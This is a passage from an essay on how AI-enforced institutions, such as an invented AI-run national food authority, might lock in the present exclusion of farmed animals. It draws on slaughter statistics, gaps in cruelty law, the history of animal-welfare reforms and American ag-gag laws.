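# How AI-stabilized institutions could lock in the present treatment of animals

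## How animals are excluded today and what lock-in means

Human institutions decide how farmed animals live and die. The animals cannot vote, sue or complain, so their interests affect these decisions only when people speak up for them or choose to buy different products. The *exclusion of animals* is the practice of making decisions that affect animals while counting their interests only through human preferences. People have improved the treatment of animals under this arrangement before, because they changed their views and then changed the law.

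AI systems are starting to do work that voters, shoppers, officials and inspectors used to do. An *AI-enforced institution* is an organization whose rules are mainly interpreted, monitored and applied by AI systems. Such institutions might keep their rules more stable than human officials ever have, so if the rules leave animals out, the omission could become very hard to undo. AI could also make it easier to undo. A camera that runs all day records more of a farm than an inspector sees on a yearly visit, and an AI assistant that explains where a meal comes from might change more minds than a leaflet does.

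### The scale of animal farming

Slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, or about 240 million a day, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on data from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The total rose by roughly 1.85% in a year when the human population grew by 0.87%, so population growth explains only part of the increase. Most of the animals killed were chickens, followed by ducks at 4.2 billion, more than all the sheep, pigs and cows together. The count omits farmed animals that die of disease or accident before slaughter, according to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*, which republishes the FAO series.

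Fish are harder to count because the FAO records them by weight. Fishcount, a project that estimates the number of individual animals, puts the farmed fish killed in 2022 at 133 billion, with a range of 86 to 181 billion. Its estimate for farmed crustaceans, such as shrimp, is 630 billion, with a range of 310 to 950 billion. Even the low end is more than three times the number of farmed land animals killed. The evidence that crustaceans feel pain is weaker than the evidence for fish or birds, though some countries now protect crabs and lobsters because of it. Fishing fleets also catch an estimated 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish each year. Compassion in World Farming (2024), which campaigns on farm animals, publicised that estimate, and its research manager co-wrote the study. A large share of the catch becomes feed for farmed animals.

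### Property and exemptions

Farmed animals are legally property. In *Rescuing Baby Goats is a Felony?* (2026), an episode of an advocacy podcast from Our Hen House, the attorney Taj Uppal describes being charged with felony grand theft in California after taking two sick baby goats from a dairy farm. Theft is defined as a wrong against the owner, and the animals' illness is not an element of the offence.

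Animals can be owned and still have legal protection. People own dogs, and every US state makes cruelty to animals a crime. Farmed animals lose most of that protection through exemptions. As Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Customary Cruelty in the Farm Industry* explains, most state cruelty laws exempt "customary farming practices" but legislators have not defined the phrase, so a practice becomes lawful when enough of the industry adopts it. On that reading, a farm that confined hens in a new way might face prosecution if it were the only one, but not if a thousand farms did the same. *Beyond the Law*, a 1990s law-journal article, objects that even if people see nothing cruel in the present customs, the exemptions leave the industry free to develop cruel ones without fear.

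Federal law adds little protection for farm animals. The Animal Welfare Act exempts them unless they are used in research, and the two federal laws on slaughter and long-distance transport leave out poultry, which account for 98% of the animals that Americans raise for food, according to the Animal Welfare Institute's *Legal Protections for Animals on Farms*. The slaughter law excludes poultry because of how the Department of Agriculture interprets it, so officials could in principle include them without a new law. Congress has shown little interest in passing one. The Animal Welfare Institute lists a 1989 bill on veal crates that never reached the full House and a 2008 bill against cruelty to farm animals that had six cosponsors and got no hearing. Scott-Reid (2026) reported in *Trump's 'New Era of Animal Welfare' Excludes Almost All Farm Animals* that the Trump administration's current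 animal welfare agenda extends protection to some animals but leaves out almost all of the 10 billion land animals that US farms raise each year.

Lawyers still contest the exemptions. *New Paper Challenges Cruelty Exemptions for Food-Producing Animals* (Gustin, 25 November 2026) reports on a lawyer's argument that could make it possible to prosecute cruelty that the law has treated as accepted practice. If prosecutors took up the argument, a practice might no longer be lawful just because it is common.

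The exemptions may not be the main problem, though. Alene Anello, a lawyer who litigates for chickens, told Current Affairs that several states have no farming exemption. Others exempt only customary practices. Leahy (2023), who directs the advocacy group Animal Outlook, argues that farmed animals fall outside the cruelty laws largely because of poor enforcement and poor access to enforcement, and less because of how legislators drafted the laws. This disagreement matters once machines enforce the laws. If Leahy is right, an AI inspector that applied the cruelty statutes to every barn would help animals a lot. If the main problem is the exemptions, the inspector would still allow the exempted practices.

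Other countries have the same pattern with different wording. *Canada's Farmed Animal Laws Leave Hundreds Of Millions Behind* (Cant, 2026) reports that Canada has no laws that set enforceable welfare standards on farms. British Columbia prohibits causing distress to farmed animals, but Law360 Canada quotes a clause that rules out a conviction where the distress results from "reasonable and generally accepted practices of animal management". The advocacy group Animal Justice is now taking the province to court over a regulation that the group argues undermines the province's cruelty laws (Guttman, 2026, *Animal Justice Takes BC to Court for Undermining Animal Cruelty Laws*).

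Legally recognising animals as sentient, meaning capable of feeling, also does little to settle how they are treated. British law formally recognises chickens as sentient and makes it an offence to cause them unnecessary suffering. But when it emerged that existing transport rules forbade lifting chickens by the legs, a routine practice on commercial farms, the government "stepped back rather than stood firm", according to The Justice Gap, a magazine about law. Fish usually lack such rules altogether. Less than 1% have any species-specific legal protection at slaughter, according to Compassion in World Farming's *The scale of fish farming exposed* (2023).

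### Who raised the worry about AI

The philosopher Peter Singer and the researcher Yip Fai Tse argued in 2022 that AI ethics had overlooked animals almost completely. They reviewed 68 published statements of AI principles and found two that could cover animals, because they mentioned "sentient beings". They also pointed out that AI already affects animals. Farms have begun to use it to track body weight, sounds and disease, which could make factory farming cheaper. Other companies use it to improve plant-based and cultivated meat, which could shrink factory farming.

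The gap has narrowed only slightly since then. Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) find in *AI Ethics Guidelines* that guidelines still mostly omit animals and that the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not mention them. But a voluntary 2025 code of practice for complying with the act gives risks to "non-human welfare" as an example of what companies should look for.

Singer and Tse later joined Adrià Moret and Soenke Ziesche to make a more general case in *AI Alignment* (2025). Alignment is the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions, preferences or values. The four claim that alignment proposals largely disregard animals, and that the resulting AI systems would therefore pose significant risks to animals, both soon and in the long term. They start from the modest moral premise that people should prevent harm to animals when doing so does not involve significant costs. They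 add that developers could give AI systems a basic level of concern for animal welfare, and that this would significantly reduce the harm that continued AI development would otherwise bring. Together, these claims imply strong moral reasons to build in at least that much concern. The argument does not require animals to count for as much as humans. In a 2026 reply to critics, listed on PhilPeople, the four explained that they chose "basic" for pragmatic reasons, not as a limit of principle.

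Most people would probably grant the premise, but the factual claims are easier to dispute. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested in 2019 that human preferences already include the well-being of animals, so an AI that served those preferences with more foresight than people have might look after animals well enough. The exclusion would then largely correct itself. Much depends on whether the AI infers preferences from what people say about cruelty or from what they buy, because the two can differ.

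Tse has also compared the present with the 1930s. As Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* retells it, fortified feed, ultraviolet lamps, antibiotics and selective breeding each made it a little easier to keep chickens indoors, and factory farming was already established by the time advocates saw where these changes were leading.

### An invented food authority

The following example and its numbers are invented. A country of ten million people has a National Food Authority, which licenses 4,000 livestock and fish farms and buys the food for 300 million school and hospital meals a year. Every citizen has an AI assistant, through which the authority reads their preferences about food and farming once a week. The authority inspects farms by camera, and AI systems interpret the rules, check the footage, issue fines and renew licences. A small human staff hears appeals. Parliament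 can amend the authority's founding statute, which requires it to serve citizens' preferences and does not mention animals.

The way preferences are counted could entrench the exclusion of animals. *Preference aggregation* means combining many people's preferences into one decision by a fixed rule, such as majority vote or a weighted sum. *Continuous preference aggregation* does this all the time, using data such as purchases, chats and short polls, in place of occasional elections. A hen has no AI assistant, so her interest in having room to spread her wings counts only if enough citizens hold a preference about it. However, a weekly count would reflect a change in citizens' views within days, while an election might take years.

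AI assistants could also help lock in the present treatment of animals. A *user-aligned assistant* is an AI system that does what its user wants, including buying things for them. If it reorders last month's chicken, this week's reading of what people want includes last month's habit. The *default*, the option people get unless they ask for another, may end up determining most of what they buy. Assistants can also carry *speciesism*, which is giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* reports that language models are good at recognising speciesist statements but often judge them morally acceptable.

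Enforcement by people changes over time, because inspectors retire, ignore violations or blow the whistle, and their successors read old rules in new ways. An AI system could apply one reading of "customary practice" to all 4,000 farms for decades. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues, argues that advanced AI could hold an institution's goals stable for far longer than that. But if people outside the authority were allowed to see the footage, cameras in every barn would also give them a fuller record of farming than any inspectorate has had.

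### What lock-in means

*Lock-in* is a state in which some feature of the world, such as a rule or a value, is very likely to persist for a very long time and is hard to reverse. Factory farming has lasted for some ninety years, but that alone does not make it a case of lock-in, because it shows only that nobody has ended it yet.

What separates lock-in from ordinary persistence is how likely change is from here on. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that parliament amends the authority's statute so that animals' interests count. If that chance stays constant, the present rule lasts another $T$ years with probability $0.98^T$, which is about 36% for fifty years and 13% for a century. Now suppose that steady counting and automated enforcement cut the yearly chance to 0.1%. The probability that the rule lasts a century is then $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. A citizen who watched only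 the first ten years would have trouble telling these cases apart, since in both of them the likeliest thing to see is no change at all. (Real reforms do not arrive at a constant rate. One scandal can open several years of change. The model is only there to show why the age of a rule is a poor guide to its future.)

What the 2% consists of therefore matters a great deal. One possibility is *moral friction*, the discomfort, open conflict and public argument that make people reconsider an accepted practice. It can start with an *exposé*, which is published evidence, often from undercover work, of a practice the public does not normally see. An *ag-gag law* can prevent this by restricting undercover entry, employment or recording at farms and slaughterhouses.

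Slow change is different from lock-in. If farms retired 4% of the remaining hen cages each year, half the cages would be gone in seventeen years, though hardly anyone would notice the change from one year to the next. That pace may still be far too slow for the hens.

The term "lock-in" also covers good values as well as bad ones. A permanent ban on slavery would fit the definition, and few people would object to it. People can lock in a good value on purpose, but doing so lightly is risky because they tend to be sure of their own values. A society that had fixed its values while it still approved of slavery would have locked in slavery. A *revision provision* is a rule that makes an institution reconsider its own rules or values and specifies who can start the process. It guards against that mistake, but it also leaves good values open to revision.

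Lock-in could preserve a practice, such as keeping hens in cages, a rule about who counts, such as one that counts only humans, or an attitude, such as indifference to what happens to hens. One of these can change while another persists. If citizens turned against cages, the authority might drop them within a month but still count only humans. If farms later adopted a crowded system for shrimp that no citizen had heard of, the shrimp would have no more standing than the hens had. The reverse happened with British chickens, when the law recognised their sentience but the government still gave way to the usual handling practice.

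Attitudes can differ from both. In the Center for Animal Law Studies' *Let's Talk Turkey*, an advocate cites polls in which 94% of Americans agree that farmed animals deserve to live free from cruelty. Agreeing is easy and reveals little about what anyone would pay or give up, but it does not look like indifference. A contributor to an online discussion, *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?*, suggests that people just like meat and make up justifications for not caring. If so, the apparent indifference might fade once an equally good substitute was available. The contributor still sees a risk that someone will ban major changes to food early on and that the ban will last, because societies sometimes make odd rules about food that benefit nobody. For the food authority, the rule of counting is probably the most serious of these to lock in. It would govern practices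 that no farmer has invented yet, and could continue to do so even in a country where most people wished animals well.

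## Identify what drove past reforms in the treatment of animals

An institution can block reform only by removing something that reform needs, so judging the food authority requires knowing what earlier reforms needed. Histories of animal protection tend to describe the same sequence. Someone witnesses and records a practice that had gone on out of sight. A newspaper or broadcaster publishes the evidence, and a public quarrel follows. A body with the power to change the rules then does so, and officials enforce the new rules.

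Most of the cases below begin this way. Their endings differ more, because changing and enforcing the rules took longer, and failed more often, than exposing the practice did. In several cases, people were also worried about something other than the animals.

### Factory farms in Britain

Ruth Harrison was a British campaigner with no scientific post. She started researching intensive farming in 1961, after an animal protection group pushed a leaflet under her door. The *Observer* newspaper ran two long articles by her in early March 1964, and her book *Animal Machines* came out on 9 March, the day after the second. *Bearing Witness* (Kirchhelle, 2021) uses Ministry of Agriculture files to show how officials reacted.

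Officials already knew most of what was in the book. One who read a review copy found nothing new in it, but expected trouble from the way Harrison had assembled the material and from the publicity. A member of parliament had introduced a bill to regulate intensive animal housing in 1960, but it failed. The ministry held that animals that grew and laid well could not be suffering much, and on 10 March a departmental meeting advised against any general inquiry.

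That position lasted about a week. The *Observer* received about 320 letters. The *Daily Mail* printed an attack on Harrison as an ill-informed housewife, then acknowledged three days later that most readers who wrote in agreed with her. By 19 March the ministry's deputy secretary was conceding that while anyone could set up an intensive farm without restrictions, "we have no satisfactory answer to the humanitarians". On 25 March officials decided that the inquiry needed independent members, because people might suspect that a purely internal one was a cover-up.

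The ministry chose the inquiry's members and did not include Harrison. The government gave the inquiry a narrow technical mandate to limit the risk of uncomfortable recommendations, according to *Animal Welfare Certification Schemes in a Knowledge Society*. Even so, the committee, led by the zoologist Rogers Brambell, went beyond the ministry's formula about thriving animals. One member, William Thorpe, who studied animal behaviour, argued in an annexe that animals could suffer from frustrated instincts as well as physical pain. The report, published in December 1965, recommended that an animal should at least have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs, according to *A Decade of Progress toward Ending the Intensive Confinement of Farm Animals*.

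The government replied in August 1966, according to Hansard (1966), the official record of parliament. It agreed to seek powers to set standards and send state vets onto farms, but declined to impose most of the detailed housing standards. The committee had admitted that these rested on its own judgement and might need revising as research advanced. Ministers said they could not usually justify making farmers spend large sums to meet standards that might soon change. They instead proposed codes of practice, which farmers could break without committing an offence, though a breach would count against a farmer whom the state prosecuted for causing unnecessary suffering. The resulting Act came into operation on 3 September 1968, according to Hansard's *Animals Brambell Report*.

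So the committee's admission of what it did not know became a reason for doing less. The same could happen at the food authority. If an AI system had to be confident about what hens need before it tightened a rule, but not before it renewed a licence, uncertainty would always keep the existing cages in use.

Harrison's book had called for an end to battery cages and to the prevailing methods of producing veal. Britain's ban on veal crates took effect in 1990, and its ban on sow stalls and tethers in 1999, when the government also announced that battery cages would be gone by 2012. Getting rid of the veal crate took about 26 years, although getting an independent inquiry had taken only a little over two weeks. Harrison spent many of those years on official advisory committees. In 1963 she had told the American biologist Rachel Carson that as each set of conditions becomes established "it becomes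 more and more difficult to change them".

Brambell's recommendations also had an influence abroad that they did not have in British law. *Animal Rights as a Mainstream Phenomenon* credits them with guiding European social thought, and reports that the Swedish parliament voted in 1988, with almost no opposition, to phase out the main confinement systems.

### Dogs and monkeys in American laboratories

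Publicity had much less effect in the United States for most of a century. *Animal Welfare Act 1966-1996* (Kreger, Jensen and Allen, eds., 1998), the proceedings of a 1996 government symposium, includes an account of this history by Christine Stevens, who founded the Animal Welfare Institute in 1951. Supporters of regulation introduced a federal bill on animal experiments in 1880, but the medical establishment defeated it at once, and no one proposed another for eighty years. The Hearst newspapers repeatedly exposed cruelty in laboratories during that time, but Stevens recalled no practical help for the animals as a result.

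Fourteen senators backed a later bill, but it never got a hearing because Lister Hill, who chaired the responsible committee, would not schedule one. Officials in the federal health department then wrote a 230-page report on the treatment of laboratory animals. When leaders of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, saw its contents, they put the copies into storage.

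A missing dog also prompted legislation. In 1965 the owner of a Dalmatian named Pepper recognised her in a newspaper photograph of animals from a dealer's overcrowded truck. The family drove to a farm where they thought the dealer had taken her, but its owner refused to let them in. Pepper had by then died on an operating table in a New York hospital. Joseph Resnick, the congressman for the district, wrote a bill that avoided the health committee by going through the agriculture committee.

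A House subcommittee held a hearing on Resnick's bill on 2 September 1965, almost three months before *Sports Illustrated* published its article about Pepper on 29 November. The American Veterinary Medical Association's *50 years later, animal welfare act is a work in progress* is therefore wrong to credit the article with prompting the bill. The famous photographs appeared later still, in *Life* magazine's issue of 4 February 1966, which carried the cover line "YOUR DOG IS IN CRUEL DANGER" and reached tens of millions of readers, according to Unti's *‘Concentration Camps for Lost and Stolen Pets’* (2007). The opening picture showed an emaciated pointer that a consultant to Stevens's institute had bought at a dog auction in Oklahoma, as Animal Welfare Institute (1966) told its supporters at the time. Stevens remembered the price as three dollars.

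Time's *Concentration Camps for Dogs* reprints a passage in which *Life*'s writers noted that Congress already had eight bills pending. The reform had therefore begun before the photographs were published, though they probably made it much harder to stop. The Senate passed the bill 85 to 0, and President Johnson signed the Laboratory Animal Welfare Act on 24 August, less than seven months after the issue appeared.

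The law initially had no money for enforcement. The chairman of the House committee that controlled spending, whose district had a notorious animal market, decided that it needed none. The budget slowly rose to $300,000 and later to a few million. The law still does not protect most rats and mice, which make up the bulk of research animals.

Fifteen years after the Act, a laboratory worker supplied the evidence. In May 1981 Alex Pacheco, a co-founder of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), took a job at a federally funded laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland, where the psychologist Edward Taub was studying how monkeys recover the use of damaged limbs. *Fielding the Truth* (Colwell, 2026) describes how, in September, Pacheco gave the police notes, photographs and statements from five expert witnesses. The police raided the laboratory, removed the monkeys and charged Taub with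 17 counts of animal cruelty.

The prosecution of Taub failed. His first trial ended in six convictions, and a second trial overturned five. In 1983 an appeal court overturned the last because Maryland's cruelty law did not apply to federally funded laboratories, according to a summary from EPFL, a Swiss university. But a House subcommittee had begun hearings in October 1981, weeks after the raid, and Congressman George Brown and Senator Bob Dole held more in 1983 and 1984. The amendments they sponsored became law on 23 December 1985 as part of a farm bill, according to AVMA's *Evolution of the AWA* (2016). The amendments required pain relief, exercise for dogs, an environment that supported primates' psychological well-being, and at least one inspection a year.

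The exposé would have changed very little if only the courts had been able to act. Enforcement stayed weak even with the amendments. In remarks he sent to the 1996 symposium, Brown recalled repeated attempts during the Reagan administration to eliminate the enforcement budget. He added that the Department of Agriculture's own inspector general had found in 1995 that the department was renewing licences for facilities that had not corrected their violations.

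### A slaughterhouse video and a promise about cages

On 30 January 2008 the Humane Society of the United States released undercover video from the Hallmark/Westland slaughterhouse in California, as CIDRAP's *Animal-cruelty probe leads to US's biggest meat recall* reported. The video showed employees abusing crippled cows to make them stand so the plant could slaughter them. Within three weeks the company recalled 143 million pounds of beef, the largest meat recall in US history. About 50 million pounds of it had gone to school lunches and other federal food programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonambulatory Livestock and the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act* (2009).

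Government inspectors had been working at the plant all along. Federal law requires them to be present whenever a plant slaughters animals, but they spend most of their time examining carcasses on the line. The inspectors' union said the inspectors at Hallmark had been told to stay away from the pens, and that only a vet, who was usually absent, could check how workers treated the animals there. A camera system can have the same weakness if its designers point it at what the rules already cover.

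The recall was about food safety. Cattle that cannot walk are more likely to have mad cow disease, so the department's rules treated most of them as unfit to eat, although the department rated the risk from the recalled meat as remote. The Consumer Federation of America's *Largest Recall in U.S. History* (2008) presented the case as a failure to protect consumers. Congress held hearings but passed no new statute. At one hearing, the company's head conceded that the plant had apparently slaughtered for food at least one cow that could not walk, according to AVMA's *Beef recall sparks hearings, tightened inspections* (2008).

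The meat and dairy industries then asked for a stricter rule, saying that it could help restore confidence in the market. In March 2009 the Department of Agriculture issued a rule excluding from the food supply all cattle that could not walk. California went further and required slaughterhouses to immediately put down any animal that could not walk, including pigs. The meat industry challenged the law, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck it down because federal law already governed the matter. Cattle gained a protection that also protected consumers and sales, but pigs, which do not carry mad cow disease, did not get the same protection.

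The European campaign End the Cage Age had far more documented public support than any of these exposés, but for years it produced no law. About 1.4 million people signed a formal citizens' initiative against cages for hens, sows, calves and other farm animals. In June 2021 the European Commission, the only body that can normally propose EU laws, promised a proposal by the end of 2023. It did not deliver one, and in 2024 the organisers took it to court. In 2025 the Commission opened a new consultation, with a proposal planned for late 2026. The campaign had evidence, publicity and a sympathetic public, but its next step depended on the Commission, which could delay.

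### What exposés do to demand

Carson hoped that *Animal Machines* would set off a consumers' revolt, but the reforms above came through ministries, committees and legislatures instead. The statistical evidence suggests why such a revolt is hard to start.

In *Impacts of Animal Well-Being and Welfare Media on Meat Demand* (2011), the agricultural economists Glynn Tonsor and Nicole Olynk counted US newspaper and magazine articles on farm animal welfare in each quarter from 1982 to 2008. They then estimated how demand for beef, pork and poultry changed with the coverage, controlling for prices and total spending. More coverage was associated with lower demand for pork and poultry, though not directly for beef. Consumers moved the spending out of meat altogether instead of switching to another kind. Tonsor and Olynk estimated that demand in 2008 would have been about 2.7% higher for pork and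 5% higher for poultry if coverage had not grown over the preceding decade.

That effect is small compared with the growth in chicken farming, but 5% of US poultry is several hundred million birds a year. The design cannot rule out that something else, such as a general shift in attitudes, caused both the articles and the fall in demand. It also measures the effect of coverage that built up slowly, which may be quite different from the effect of one shocking video.

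Randomised trials deal with the first problem, and their results are mostly discouraging. Maya Mathur and colleagues (2021) assigned about 650 people to watch either a documentary that argued for eating less meat or an unrelated video. When they asked participants twelve days later what they had been eating, they found no meaningful difference between the groups. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (2025), a meta-analysis by Seth Green, Benny Smith and Mathur, pooled 112 interventions with about 87,000 participants. It included only trials that measured consumption at least a day after the intervention. The interventions ranged from appeals about animals or health to changes in menus. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the median to about the 53rd percentile.

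Exposés can still have an effect. The trials measure what an average viewer eats, so they miss what a few people do as campaigners and citizens, which is how Pacheco, Harrison and the people who wrote to *Life* mattered. Suppose that footage from one of the food authority's farms appalled a million people, and that 2% of them wrote to parliament while nearly all of them went on buying eggs. Parliament would receive 20,000 letters, but a system that inferred preferences from purchases would record almost no change.

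### Does reform need friction?

The idea behind moral friction is older than the worry about AI. Martin Luther King Jr. wrote in his 1963 letter from Birmingham jail that protest had to create enough tension to make a community face a question it had refused to negotiate. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues more generally in *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), using the British abolition of slavery, that people with power over others tend to hold moral views that suit them. Argument alone seldom corrects this bias because the powerful can ignore arguments. Petitions, boycotts and open resistance force them to respond with reasons, some of which turn out to be bad.

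According to the sociologists James Jasper and Jane Poulsen (1995), the process might begin in an individual with a "moral shock," an event or piece of information that outrages a person so much that they become inclined to act, even if they know nobody in the movement. Pacheco fits this description, since *The Silver Spring Monkeys* (Pacheco and Francione, 1985) traces his activism to the day in 1978 when he first entered a slaughterhouse.

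The British ministry's files support Anderson's version fairly well. They contain no sign that officials had become more sympathetic to calves. The officials had a stock answer, that thriving animals cannot be suffering, and it had worked for years because nobody with influence had pressed them on it. Once thousands of people were asking the question at the same time, the officials could see that the answer would not satisfy anyone. An AI system that replied privately and politely to each citizen's complaint might prevent this from happening, because no one would have to defend the answer in public.

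People can also relieve their discomfort by deciding that the animal has less of a mind, instead of reconsidering how they treat it. *Don't Mind Meat?* (Bastian et al., 2012) found that people who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards rated the animal's mental capacities lower than people who expected to eat fruit. Conflict can also turn the public against the people who start it. Colwell writes that public opinion moved away from the animal movement around 2000, after the group Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty had harassed a testing company's employees and made bomb threats. Congress responded with a law against the campaigners. Several states have responded to undercover filming with "ag-gag" laws that restrict it.

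Some progress has also come through fairly calm negotiation. Dale Schwindaman, who ran the federal animal care programme, told the 1996 symposium that regulators, industry and welfare groups had recently agreed on many disputed standards for captive marine mammals. But that was thirty years after the Act, when the law already required the government to set standards. Conflict seems to matter most for getting people to consider a question they would rather avoid. After that, more conflict may not help, and threats against individuals have done harm.

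This also gives the strongest reason to think that AI could reduce friction without stopping reform. If a system detected that hens were suffering and had a duty to raise the matter, nobody would need to protest to draw attention to it. But the food authority has no such duty. Its statute requires it to serve citizens' preferences, so it would act for animals only when citizens did.

### Other explanations for the same reforms

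Fear for human health drove some past reforms. Upton Sinclair spent seven weeks undercover in Chicago's meatpacking industry and wrote *The Jungle* (1906) to draw attention to the workers. Readers were more disturbed by the dirt, and the laws that followed dealt with food safety. Harrison told Carson that cruelty "causes only momentary interest" while doubts about the food might last longer, and she devoted a good part of *Animal Machines* to antibiotics and chemical residues. In the Hallmark case, nearly all of the response came from health rules.

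But health concerns cannot explain the two laboratory cases, since the animals were not used for food. In 1966 many families had a different private interest in reform, because they feared that thieves would steal their dogs. The Silver Spring case comes closest to reform for the animals' own sake. The resulting amendments made real changes, but Brown himself called them moderate. This pattern suggests that reform is less likely for farmed fish and shrimp, which nobody keeps as family members and whose suffering does not obviously make anyone ill.

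Well-connected people also did a lot of the work. Stevens was married to a wealthy property investor, and her institute had its offices in the Empire State Building. She personally took the evidence on dog dealers to Henry Luce, the founder of *Life*, and made sure every member of Congress got a copy of a British report on animal experiments. In Britain, Carson's name was more prominent on the cover of *Animal Machines* than Harrison's. Connections like these help explain who succeeded, but not when. Stevens had been lobbying since the early 1950s, and her preferred bill was still stuck when the Dalmatian disappeared.

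Economics may have mattered more than any argument. In 1964, British officials worried that even rumours of legal standards would make large poultry producers hesitate to invest, and one official suggested standards no stricter than what good commercial farms already did. A rule like that costs the industry little but also changes little. Technology sometimes ends a practice before the argument about it is settled. Reformers in the United States had campaigned for decades against the beating and overloading of cart horses, and tractors and trucks then ended most of it. The country had about 25 million working and riding horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. If technology replaced meat in the same way, the food authority's rules for counting preferences might matter less than they appear to.

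These cases are also a biased sample, since they are well known because something came of them. If a hundred exposés appeared over some period and four led to a law, historians would write about the four, and a reader might conclude that publicity usually works. The Hearst stories, the report that NIH put into storage and the British bill of 1960 are among the failures that left a record, but many others must have left none. We can therefore learn from the successful cases how reform happened, but not how often exposés succeed, and the true rate may be very low.

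### A checklist of drivers

Because the steps depend on one another, a system can stop reform by weakening only one of them. The earlier example gave the invented country a 2% yearly chance that parliament would amend the food authority's statute. One way to get that figure is to suppose that a serious exposé appears in half of all years, that one exposé in five sets off a major public argument, and that parliament acts on one such argument in five:

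$$0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.02$$

If the authority keeps its footage secret and exposés become twenty times rarer, the yearly chance of reform falls to 0.1%, even though the public is as easy to upset as before and parliament is as willing to act. If there were also a separate route that did not need an exposé, such as pressure from a trading partner, with a 1% chance each year, the total under secrecy would be about 1.1%. An independent second route therefore protects against the failure of the first, much as the agriculture committee did when the health committee would not act.

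AI would improve some of the weakest steps in reform, such as enforcement. The 1966 American law began with no money for inspectors, whereas the food authority could apply a new rule to all 4,000 farms as soon as parliament passed it. That would help animals a great deal if someone could still get the rule passed. The table lists what the past cases depended on and what to ask about a proposed system.

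| What reform depended on | Where it was weak or missing | What to ask about the food authority |
|---|---|---|
| A witness from outside the industry | Inspectors at Hallmark/Westland rarely saw the pens | Who outside the authority can see the footage, including footage of practices that break no rule? |
| Publication to a large audience | NIH put a critical report into storage | Can staff, researchers and journalists publish findings without the authority's consent? |
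| Officials who must answer in public | British officials relied for years on the claim that productive animals were not suffering | Does a named person have to give reasons when many citizens object? |
| More than one body able to act | One committee chairman blocked a Senate bill; the European Commission missed its own deadline | If one office refuses to consider a change, who else can take it up? |
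| Allies with a stake of their own | Pigs gained little from a rule about mad cow disease | What happens to animals whose treatment poses no risk to people? |
| A change that producers can afford | Britain declined to impose most housing standards in 1966 because of cost and uncertainty | Who pays for research and for converting farms, and which side has to prove its case? |
| Money and powers for enforcement | The 1966 American law began with no budget | Do the cameras and fines follow automatically when parliament changes a rule? |
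| Advocates who can persist for decades | The veal crate outlasted Harrison's book by 26 years | Do critics have a lasting place in the process, or only a chance to complain? |

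## Check who can see and publish what happens on farms

In the worked example, secrecy made exposés twenty times rarer and cut the yearly chance of reform from 2% to 0.1%. Several American states have tried to make exposés rarer through "ag-gag" laws. These laws are the best-documented attempt to cut off the information needed for reform, partly because animal groups have sued over them since 2013, forcing states to defend them in court. According to Colwell, the columnist Mark Bittman coined the name in 2011, and six states have such laws today: Alabama, Arkansas, Iowa, Missouri, Montana and North Dakota.

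Opponents of reform can also leave information about farms available but take away people's power to act on it. For example, the pork industry has spent years trying to undo Proposition 12, a California law that restricts the sale of meat and eggs from tightly confined animals.

### How the laws stop an investigation

An undercover investigator usually applies for a job at a farm without mentioning that an animal group is paying them. They work there for weeks or months with a hidden camera and give the footage to the group, which takes it to the police or the press. Ag-gag laws interfere at different points in this process.

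The oldest design is a ban on recording. Kansas passed the first one in 1990, making it a crime to enter an animal facility without the owner's consent in order to take pictures, if the person intended to damage the business. North Dakota and Montana followed in 1991, and Montana's law allows up to ten years in prison. The intent requirement protects people who take pictures without meaning harm, but it gives investigators less protection because a group that publishes footage of a farm often does hope the farm will lose customers.

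Other laws punish people who get into farms by deception. In Alabama it is a crime to enter a farm under false pretences to do something the farm has not authorised. Iowa's 2012 law made it a crime to lie on a job application while planning to do something the owner had not allowed. If the application asks about membership of animal protection groups, an investigator who belongs to one must either admit it and probably not get the job, or lie and commit an offence.

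In 2021, Iowa passed a law against trespassing with a camera. Trespass was already illegal, but a trespasser who knowingly uses a camera now commits an aggravated misdemeanour the first time and a felony after that.

Missouri's rapid-reporting law requires anyone who works with farm animals and records what they believe to be abuse to give the recording to the police within 24 hours. There is a reasonable case for this duty, because an investigator who films cruelty for two months also lets it continue for that long. But the duty ends an investigation within a day of the first recording of abuse. The farm can then blame one bad employee, and nobody learns whether the abuse was routine. Alex Pacheco worked in the Silver Spring laboratory from May to September before he went to the police. Under a rule like Missouri's, he would have had to hand over his first photograph of abuse within a day.

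Arkansas lets the owner sue instead of making any of this a crime. The owner can sue over an employee who took the job in order to record, for example, and a court can award up to $5,000 for each day of violation. This design is also harder to challenge, because no official enforces it and critics have trouble showing that anyone is about to use it against them. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Ag-Gag Timeline* records that trial judges dismissed the first challenges to both the Arkansas law and a similar one in North Carolina for this kind of reason. Appeals courts revived both cases, but the dismissal delayed the North Carolina challenge by more than a year.

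### What the courts decided

For two decades the three early laws attracted little attention. In 2004 the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, published one covering filming at animal facilities, and several states later adopted nearly identical language. The main wave came after 2011, with laws passed in Iowa, Utah and Missouri in 2012, Idaho in 2014, North Carolina in 2015 and Arkansas in 2017.

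The Animal Legal Defense Fund and its allies filed the first lawsuit, against Utah, in July 2013, and a federal judge struck down Utah's law four years later. Meanwhile, a case against Idaho had reached the Ninth Circuit. Each circuit is a federal appeals court whose rulings bind only the group of states it covers. In January 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that making a recording is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. It struck down Idaho's ban on recording farm operations because the ban singled out one subject and the state had not shown that it was necessary. The court also struck down Idaho's ban on entering a farm by misrepresentation, but upheld the ban on getting a job by misrepresentation with intent to harm the employer.

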